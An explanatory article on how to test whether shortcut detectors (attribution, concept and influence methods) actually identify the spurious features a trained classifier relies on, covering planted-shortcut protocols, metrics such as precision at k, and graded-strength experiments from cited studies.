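# How to test whether shortcut detectors find the features a model really uses

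## What a shortcut detector claims

A shortcut detector is a tool that flags features of the input on which a trained machine-learning model may wrongly depend. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of film reviews labelled positive or negative, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. Training doesn't specify which properties of a review make it positive, so the model can use any property that correlates with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Detectors are meant to catch this kind of dependence early, but their flags can be wrong, and checking one requires a separate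 experiment.

A sentiment classifier sorts texts into positive and negative. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that praises Steven Spielberg as a storyteller but says he failed to please this time. The classifier marks it positive because the name "Spielberg" appeared mostly in positive reviews in the training data. Suppose a detector now flags "Spielberg" as a shortcut.

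### Three claims in one flag

That flag combines three claims: the name correlates with positive labels in the data, this model relies on the name, and the name is not part of what the model is supposed to judge. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the model is supposed to judge. It becomes a *shortcut* only when a particular trained model relies on it. A *genuine feature* is part of what the model is supposed to judge, such as the word "terrible" in a review.

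A feature a correlates with a label y when P(y | a) ≠ P(y), which can be checked by counting examples in the data. Suppose 100 reviews in a large, balanced training set mention Spielberg and 80 of them are positive. The odds of a positive label are 4 to 1 among those reviews and about 1 to 1 among the rest, so the odds ratio is about 4. This calculation doesn't involve running the model, so it cannot show what the model does.

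A model *relies* on a feature if its output would change if the feature changed and everything else relevant stayed the same. To test this with an intervention, a tester replaces "Spielberg" with the name of an unknown director, runs the same model again and records the shift in the predicted probability of "positive", Δp = p(positive | edited review) − p(positive | original review). A clearly negative Δp over many reviews is evidence that the model relies on "Spielberg".

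A feature can correlate strongly with a label without a model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper studies MNLI (also called MultiNLI), a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava collected ten correlated patterns, had a language model edit each one out of sample sentences while preserving the label, and measured Δp for two small language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), after training both on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds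 ratio was 10.01. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model, so a list of "the shortcuts in MNLI" is only a list of candidates.

Whether a feature is legitimate for the task is a judgement that can't be made by measuring the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious.

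Researchers disagree about where to draw this line in language. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task, even the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment, because negation or sarcasm can reverse any word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with a toy grammar of restaurant reviews. If pizza mostly gets praise, "pizza" correlates with the positive label, although swapping it for "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. If plain and negated phrasings are equally common under both labels, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" correlates with the label, yet changing either one flips the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. His causal notion, under which a correlated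 word is spurious if changing it leaves the label unchanged, is more useful for judging detectors, because if every correlated word is spurious, a detector that flags "amazing" has made no mistake about the task.

Some features are awkward even on the causal view. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate them with two quantities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
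- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. In natural language inference, "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency, since a reader needs the word but cannot decide from it alone. Deleting "not" would change even a perfect reader's answer, so the same change in a model's output is no sign of a fault. A model would be at fault if it predicted "contradiction" whenever "not" appeared. To catch that, a tester has to keep the word fixed and vary the sentence around it.

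### Why human agreement does not show reliance

A common way to validate a detector is to ask people about the features it flags. Wang and colleagues asked three crowd workers "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence" for each flagged word. The workers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, but they could answer the question without knowing about the model. A "no" for "Spielberg" supports the judgement that the task doesn't justify using the name, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses it. A program that listed directors' names from a film encyclopaedia would do very well on this test without running the classifier.

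Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether, because people who could already tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

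### The families of detector

Corpus statistics look only at the data. A popular measure is pointwise mutual information, log [p(y | word) / p(y)], which has the defect that a word seen once can top the ranking. Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic instead,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that carry the label and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For the imagined Spielberg counts, p̂ = 0.8, p₀ = 0.5 and n = 100, so z = 6. A word with 10,000 occurrences reaches the same z at p̂ = 0.53. This is how words as bland as "for" and "to" come out as strongly associated with the neutral label in SNLI, an older inference dataset. Evidence of this kind bears on correlation alone.

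Attribution methods score each part of one input by its contribution to the model's output. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares the main methods for text. In text models, each token (a word or piece of a word) is represented as a list of numbers called its embedding.

- The *gradient* method takes the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding and uses the size of that derivative as the score. A variant multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself, which allows negative scores.
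- *Integrated gradients* deals with the problem that gradients can fall to almost nothing once a model is confident. It moves in small steps from an uninformative baseline, such as all zeros, to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline.
- *LIME* makes many copies of the text with random words masked or deleted, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The weights of the linear model are the scores.

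These methods do examine the model, but they can contradict each other. In one film-review sentence from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, LIME gives it the lowest and integrated gradients gives it a middling one, all for the same BERT model. A developer who suspected that the model relied on the names of film people could not tell from these scores whether it did. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report similar disagreement in an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to the methods' different assumptions, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent. They also warn that most attribution scores measure association relative to some reference input,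 and count as causal effects only under assumptions that papers seldom state. An attribution score can therefore suggest that a model relies on a feature, but an intervention is still needed to confirm it.

Concept activation methods measure a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user must choose in advance, which can be broader than a single word. The user gathers inputs that contain the concept, such as reviews that mention any famous director, and inputs that lack it. The user then fits a linear boundary between the model's internal activations on the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and the derivative of the model's output along that direction measures the sensitivity.

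Influence functions rank training examples by their effect on a given prediction. They estimate how the model's error on that prediction would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. If a model wrongly labels a review "positive" and the most influential examples are all glowing reviews of Spielberg films, the cause is easy to guess, but a person has to notice what the examples have in common.

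Comparing datasets is an attempt to automate the judgement about the task. Wang and colleagues check whether a word that matters to the model on film reviews also matters on restaurant reviews, as "good" does and "Spielberg" does not. Inferring that a word is a shortcut because it matters on only one dataset is unreliable, since "delicious" is also confined to one kind of review but is genuine evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

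The newest family of detectors uses language models to propose candidate features. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model reads training examples with the labels hidden and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The code then runs over the dataset, and statistical tests discard patterns that do not correlate with a label. This method can find features that word counts miss, such as the length of the hypothesis or its overlap with the premise, but not topic or style, which nobody can write as a fixed rule. The tests show only that a pattern correlates with a label, so someone must still intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the pattern.

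### Why ordinary test accuracy hides shortcuts

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so a feature that correlates with the label in one also correlates with it in the other. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location, and all three rules do well on a test set drawn the same way. This network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

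The effect is even harder to see with "Spielberg". If 100 of 10,000 test reviews mention him and 80 of those are positive, a classifier that labels all 100 positive gets 20 wrong. Even if a careful reader would have got all 100 right, the shortcut lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

One remedy is a test set on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. The best-known example is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built for natural language inference. It targets three rules of thumb, each with cases where the rule wrongly predicts entailment:

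- *Lexical overlap*: the premise entails any sentence made of its own words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- *Subsequence*: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced".
- *Constituent*: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept".

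Following these rules helps a model do well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support lexical overlap and 261 that contradict it. For each rule, HANS has 5,000 sentence pairs that follow it and 5,000 that break it. In 2019, BERT and three older models scored well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rule held, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it failed, when guessing would give 50%. Later models of the same type did better. Ravuru and Srivastava report 74% accuracy on HANS as a whole for RoBERTa and about 52% for BERT. These figures come from small models trained on MNLI, so they are weak evidence about the large language models of 2026.

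A low score on HANS may also partly reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than a shortcut, because HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues tested a larger RoBERTa on pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. It got 56.2% of these pairs right on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI.

*Worst-group accuracy* needs no new test set. The tester divides the existing one into groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of the spurious feature, computes accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. For MNLI and negation words this makes six groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives their sizes in a commonly used training split:

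| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Contradictions make up 76% of the examples with a negation word and 30% of the others. Entailments with a negation word make up only 0.7% of the data, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on this split in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and it reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in its worst group. The gap is consistent with reliance on negation words, but it could also arise partly because a model learns less well from 1,521 examples than from 67,376. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

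Both HANS and worst-group accuracy depend on somebody having named the feature beforehand. A detector is supposed to find features that nobody has named, and natural data come with no list of the features a model really uses to check its output against. Bastings and colleagues point out that developers usually do not know the shortcut in advance and cannot read it off the network. Researchers have instead compared attribution methods with human reasoning, gradients, drops in predicted probability and simpler stand-in models, and have given conflicting advice about which method to trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. To know the right answer in advance, testers have to plant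 a shortcut in the training data themselves.

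## Planting a shortcut and checking that the detector finds it

A *planted shortcut* is a spurious feature that testers deliberately add to the training data so that they know what the model learned. They train a model on the altered data, run the detector, and see whether it flags the feature. They also have to confirm that the model relies on the feature, because a detector is correct not to flag a feature the model doesn't use.

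### A protocol for text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues worked this idea out as a six-step protocol for testing attribution methods on text:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the method ought to find, and decide which tokens will carry it.
2. Copy some real training examples, insert the shortcut tokens, set the labels as the shortcut dictates, and add the copies to the original data. Build a test set in the same way, with the shortcut in every example.
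3. Train two models of the same design, one on the original data and one on the mixed data.
4. Use the accuracy of both models to check that the second one relies on the shortcut.
5. Apply each attribution method to the second model and rank the tokens of every synthetic test example by score.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The tokens are made-up words, so no ordinary example can contradict the rule. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two of the protocol's authors, call them "zeroa" and "onea" in a blog post. They carry three types of shortcut:

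- *Single token*: "zeroa" anywhere in a text makes the label 0 (negative), and "onea" makes it 1 (positive).
- *Token in context*: the same two tokens set the label, but only if a third special token also appears in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first sets the label.

The last two imitate real sentiment classifiers, which can ignore most of a film review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone gives no information about the film.

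To make an ordered-pair example, a program picks a real text and an order at random, inserts the two tokens in that order at random positions no more than 50 tokens apart, and sets the label to match the order, regardless of the text's original sentiment. These examples make the training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues did not tune that percentage. They wanted enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut, but not so many that they hurt its performance on ordinary text.

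For the two-token types, they also added lone shortcut tokens to some of the ordinary data without changing the labels. Otherwise a model could treat every text with a strange word as a separate kind of input. In the ordered-pair case, the lone tokens also mean that the model has to detect both tokens, because in the synthetic examples the first token alone is enough to predict the label.

Step 4 tests both models on the synthetic test set. The model trained on mixed data should get almost everything right, which shows that it learned the shortcut and applies it to new texts. The model trained on the original data should score 50%, which shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Every mixed-data model scored at least 99.7%,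 and every original-data model scored 50%. Planting the shortcut lowered accuracy on unmodified test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcut types.

These checks are necessary because a model may ignore a planted feature, as BERT and RoBERTa did with one of the correlated patterns in MNLI. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar case in synthetic data for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A classifier could pick out a real statistical artifact in the data, but an intervention showed no measurable difference in the model's reliance on shortcuts. Anyone who tested a detector with that artifact and skipped step 4 would have blamed the detector for missing a shortcut that did not exist.

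### Precision at k and mean rank

Two numbers summarise how well a ranking recovers the planted tokens. Let G(x) be the set of shortcut tokens in example x, let k be their number, and let top_r(x) be the r tokens with the highest scores. Over a test set D,

precision at k = (1/|D|) Σ |top_k(x) ∩ G(x)| / k,

mean rank = (1/|D|) Σ min{r : top_r(x) contains all of G(x)}.

Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens in the list that belong to the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens.

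The invented sentence "the zeroa plot drags but onea the cast shines" has nine tokens, two of which form the shortcut. Its label is negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If one method ranks the tokens "zeroa", "drags", "onea", and then the rest, its precision is 1/2 because one of its top two tokens belongs to the shortcut, and its rank is 3 because the second shortcut token comes third. If another method ranks them "zeroa", "shines", "drags", "cast", "plot", "but", "onea", its precision is also 1/2, but its rank is 7. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2, while a random order would average a precision of 2/9 and a rank of 6.7. The second method therefore ranks one shortcut token first but does no better than chance at finding the other.

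The precision expected from guessing depends on the length of the text. For a two-token shortcut, it is about 0.1 in a 20-token sentence and 0.01 in a 200-token review, so a precision of 0.5 on long reviews is far better than guessing. But a developer who sees only one of the two tokens may still draw the wrong conclusion about what the model does.

### How the attribution methods scored

The table gives the precision at k that Bastings and colleagues measured on full film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Integrated gradients used a placeholder token as its baseline here, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

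| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
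| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradient. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its embedding, and the rows differ only in how they turn that list into a single score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, while the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has an L2 norm of 4.2 but a mean of 0. A much weaker gradient of (0.5, 0.5) has a norm of only 0.7 but a mean of 0.5. On BERT, over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the L2 norm scored between 0.87 and 1.0 and the mean between 0.34 and 0.46. Some researchers had advised against the norm because it cannot show whether a token counts for or against a label. That is a drawback for other purposes, but not for testing whether the model uses the token at all.

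Scores also depended on other settings. On the single-token shortcut in full reviews, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.59 with an all-zero baseline, the same as gradient times input, and 0.99 with the placeholder token as the baseline. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME's score on the ordered pair rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, then levelled off.

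A method that works well on one model or shortcut may work poorly on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the three datasets but scored 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews. The L2 norm, the best method for BERT, scored about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, roughly what a method would get by always finding one token and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its design lets signals skip layers, but they did not test this.

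Testers should therefore repeat the protocol with their own model design, text length and method settings, and with a shortcut at least as complicated as the one they fear. Bastings and colleagues also want testers to repeat it for shortcuts based on syntax or word overlap, which their experiments do not cover. Ignoring the settings can make a whole family of detectors look useless. For example, an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single planted tokens only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of the mean.

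Their figures come from one training run per model, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. On toxic comments with an ordered pair, for example, the L2 norm on the LSTM scored 0.56 and the mean 0.60. The two methods differ more clearly in rank, because a reader has to check 13 tokens to find the pair with the norm and 21 with the mean.

### Removing the genuine signal from images and text

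Bastings and colleagues left the ordinary data intact and confirmed the model's reliance afterwards. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, secure it in advance by damaging the genuine signal. They call the results semi-natural datasets. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Then they alter the inputs to match the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

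p* = max(r, 1 − r),

so a model that clearly exceeds p* must be using the watermark. At r = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and the watermark is the only feature worth learning.

A model could beat this limit by luck on a small test set. The probability of getting at least m of N examples right without the watermark is at most

Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = m to N.

With 200 test images and p* = 0.5, that is about 0.3% for 120 correct answers, and it is practically zero for 190.

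The label noise fixes a weakness in earlier tests. Adebayo and colleagues had paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds, but Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could also do well on the animals alone. Even if a planted shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, the model may not use it when the genuine feature predicts the label just as well.

A second refinement concerns absence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. An attribution method that highlights the empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to every region that any of the alterations could have touched. Their score is the share of total attribution inside that region,

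Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole input,

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel or word i. For a near-perfect model at r = 0.5 it should be close to 100%.

Researchers collected photographs of bird species that are hard to tell apart and trained 100 image classifiers, each with one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. On these models, none of the five attribution methods tested consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of the other features. It placed 69% of its attribution in these regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence, so they could mislead a developer about why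 the model rejected an image.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models reached over 97% accuracy, which they could only do by using the articles. The researchers then examined attention weights, which set how much each word counts when some networks combine the words of a text. Many researchers had read these weights as explanations. In the first run, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

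Zhou and colleagues then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and left decoys in the other half. In one such dataset, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention across 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one of these runs, all the attention was on the informative articles, but the repeats did not reproduce this. A method can therefore pass or fail by accident if it is tested on only one trained model.

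They also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. With a suitable limit on the number of words, these models found nearly all the informative articles when there were no decoys. With decoys present, the models sometimes selected the decoys and left out informative articles. Decoys are easy to add to any planted test, and they show whether a detector has found the shortcut or merely words that look like it.

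*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests image heatmaps in a similar way. It places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scene does not predict the shape, so any attribution to the scene is an error. A tester can't assume this about the background in an ordinary photograph of a bird, because the model may really be using it. However, the test doesn't show which part of a shape the model uses. A model might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a heatmap that covers only that corner would then be correct.

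### Testing at several shortcut strengths

All these tests use models that depend almost completely on the planted shortcut. Models can also rely on natural shortcuts to varying degrees, and a developer may want to know whether retraining has reduced that reliance. In a graded test, the tester trains a series of models, each on data with a stronger shortcut than the last. For each model, the tester measures reliance without the detector, for example by how much accuracy drops when the shortcut is removed, and then records the detector's score. The score should rise and fall with the measured reliance.

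Zhou and colleagues did this by varying r from 0.5 to 1, and they worked out how much attribution the planted feature should get. Let a(S) be the model's accuracy when only the features in S are available, M the altered region and O the rest of the image. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors, gives the altered region

v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅)] + ½[a(M ∪ O) − a(O)].

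With no features, accuracy is 0.5. A near-perfect model scores about 1 whenever M is available and at most r from O alone, so v(M) is at least ½ × 0.5 + ½(1 − r). The two regions together raise accuracy by 0.5, so the altered region's share is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.7, it should receive at least 80% of the attribution.

Across 120 models, only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear decline as r rose. The plain gradient followed the predicted range for images with the watermark but not for those without it. These results are weaker evidence against the methods than the results at r = 0.5, because the prediction divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution method explains one output at a time.

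Other graded tests use features that occur naturally. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) studied pacemakers in chest X-rays. A pacemaker often accompanies heart disease, so a model can use it as a shortcut for an enlarged heart. They built three training sets in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart also had a pacemaker, with the last set fully balanced. They then used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to add or remove the pacemaker in test images while changing as little else as possible. Their score is the mean absolute change in the classifier's predicted probability.

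It was 0.36 for the model trained at 100%, 0.15 at 75% and 0.12 at 50%. An independent measure, the drop in AUROC from test data with the same correlation to balanced data, moved in the same direction. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It fell from 0.98 to 0.58 for the 100% model and barely changed for the 50% model. The ordering was the same for chest drains, rulers in photographs of skin lesions, and smiles in a task about age.

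The balanced model's score of 0.12 may reflect some remaining reliance on pacemakers, or the diffusion model may have changed other parts of the image. The average signed change helps to distinguish between these explanations. When the edit removed a pacemaker, the predicted probability of an enlarged heart fell by an average of 0.40 for the 100% model but did not fall on average for the balanced one. Most of the 0.12 therefore comes from shifts in both directions that cancel out in the average, which looks more like noise from the editing than a shortcut. Without the balanced model for comparison, a tester could have mistaken a score of 0.12 for evidence of a shortcut.

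In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained small networks to classify dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog pictures and varied the share of patched dogs in finer steps, using 17 values from 0% to 100%. They measured reliance on the patch by adding it to test pictures of ships and counting how many the model still got right.

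Their detector finds the training images that push the model most strongly towards the wrong answer on a given test image, then computes which pixels in those training images are responsible. As the share of patched dogs grew, the models mistook more patched ships for dogs, and more of the most influential pixels lay inside the patch. A working detector should show this trend, but each data point is based on only five test images, with ten training images for each.

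As the share of training dogs with the patch rose in this experiment, accuracy on patched ships fell early, but accuracy on dogs without the patch held up until nearly every training dog had one. A model can learn that the patch means "dog" and still recognise dogs without it. A tester who measured reliance only by removing the patch from dogs would have found almost no reliance when a moderate share of training dogs had the patch, and would have counted the detector's correct flags as false alarms.

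Bacha and George also show a case where ordinary heatmaps cannot reveal the shortcut. They put a red square on training pictures of sheep but not on the test pictures, and the model then often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, highlighted the sheep because the square was not in the picture to highlight.

Some shortcuts have no outline that a person could check. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare three models to find them. Their method, OSCAR, needs the model under test, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third model trained to predict the suspect attribute, such as a patient's sex. It has four steps:

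1. Compute an attribution map for every test image and every model, and divide each map into regions.
2. Rank the regions in each map by average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per model.
3. Use linear regression to remove from the tested model's ranking, and from the attribute model's ranking, whatever the baseline's ranking predicts.
4. Correlate the two remainders. The result is a partial correlation.

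A high partial correlation means that the tested model relies more than the baseline on the regions that predict the attribute. One experiment trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Of 10,000 training pictures, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women with other hair colours. The partial correlation for a standard image network was 0.96. As Achara and colleagues added more of these exceptions, up to 40% of the training data, the correlation fell below zero and accuracy in the worst group rose. In chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut, the correlation fell towards zero.

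The simple correlation between the tested model's ranking and the attribute model's ranking, with no baseline, responded less and hardly changed for the X-rays. Much of the method's sensitivity therefore comes from the baseline, which a developer can train only with enough labelled exceptions. The method also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in each.

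The same series of models can show that a detector is poor. Many researchers look for shortcuts by testing whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from the model's internal activations. For the hair models, the AUROC of such a classifier was 0.982 with the strongest shortcut and 0.972 with balanced data. The classifier could read gender from both models, but only the first model depended on gender.

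Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) had met this problem in radiology and dermatology in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. A patient's age can be a shortcut for a diagnosis, but it can also be a legitimate clue, since many diseases become more common with age. Their test varies how much information about age the model contains, without changing the data. The network has shared layers with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. During training, they multiply the signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A negative factor pushes the shared layers to discard information about age, and a positive one pushes them to keep it.

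Brown and colleagues repeat the training with many factors and check whether the differences in performance between age groups follow the amount of age information. If they do, a shortcut is a likely cause. In one set of results in the 2022 preprint, reducing the age information appeared to make the model slightly fairer but lowered its overall performance. In other cases, they found that shortcuts did not cause the unfairness. Such a series is useful where nobody can plant the feature. However, discarding age information may also discard signs of disease that go with age, and the series tests newly trained models instead of the one already in use.

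### When the scores move the wrong way

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, compared several concept methods on one graded series. They put a solid block of colour, with a different colour for each class, into 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates. They measured reliance on the block by an accuracy gap,

Δ(s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images with the block at rate s.

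The gap is near zero at first and becomes more negative as the model depends more on the block. The concept methods scored a fixed list of real concepts, such as smiling or blond hair, rather than the block itself. These concepts should matter less as the model relies more on the block, so a good method's average score should fall along with Δ(s), and the correlation between them should be positive.

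| Method | CelebA (faces) | COCO-Stuff (objects and scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Hide and Seek, the paper's new method, masks the part of an image that shows a concept and measures the change in the model's output. TCAV is the original concept activation method. The concept bottleneck methods train a simpler model to imitate the classifier using only concept scores, then read each concept's importance from the simpler model's weights. The three versions get their concept scores from different networks.

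The −0.84 is the most striking failure, but Tokas and colleagues trace it largely to a single point. At a rate of 100%, the classifier's accuracy on clean images collapsed, its outputs had little to do with real concepts, and the imitation produced arbitrarily large weights. The average score therefore rose sharply when it should have been lowest. A developer using this method on a model with a severe shortcut would have seen real concepts appear to be at their most important.

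With 11 points, one extreme value can determine the sign of an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Suppose a method's scores for real concepts fall steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first ten rates and then jump to 5. The Pearson correlation between score and rate is +0.31, as if the concepts became more important. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is −0.5. A plot would be more informative than either figure because it would show that the method works up to 90% and fails at 100%. The sign changes between datasets in the table are harder to explain by one extreme value, and they make TCAV and the other two bottleneck versions look unreliable in this setting.

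Even the successful scores show only that Hide and Seek detects the declining importance of real concepts, which is a sign that the model is relying on something else. They don't show that it would have identified the coloured block.

### Whether planted shortcuts are too easy

The main objection to planting is that artificial shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones. This matters because people need detectors most for features they would not notice themselves. The token "zeroa" has no other meaning and, as a single-token shortcut, decides the label every time. In the earlier example, "Spielberg" went with a positive label in 80% of reviews, and it will often appear alongside real praise. A detector could reliably find "zeroa" and miss "Spielberg". Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this concern when they varied the size of the watermark's lettering. SHAP gave more attribution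 to the more visible watermarks, although the models used the faint ones too.

One reply is that failing an easy test is still informative. Zhou and colleagues present their criteria as necessary conditions and compare them to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of code. They suggest that developers do a "dry run" on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before analysing a real one. If the objection is right, a detector that misses "zeroa" will do even worse on "Spielberg", so the objection strengthens negative results and weakens only positive ones. Detectors have often failed such tests, including gradient times input on BERT and attention weights on the beer reviews.

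Testers can also make the planted shortcuts harder to find. Two-token shortcuts, decoys and faint watermarks revealed differences between methods that had looked equally good on simpler shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues propose using generative models to create planted features that look natural.

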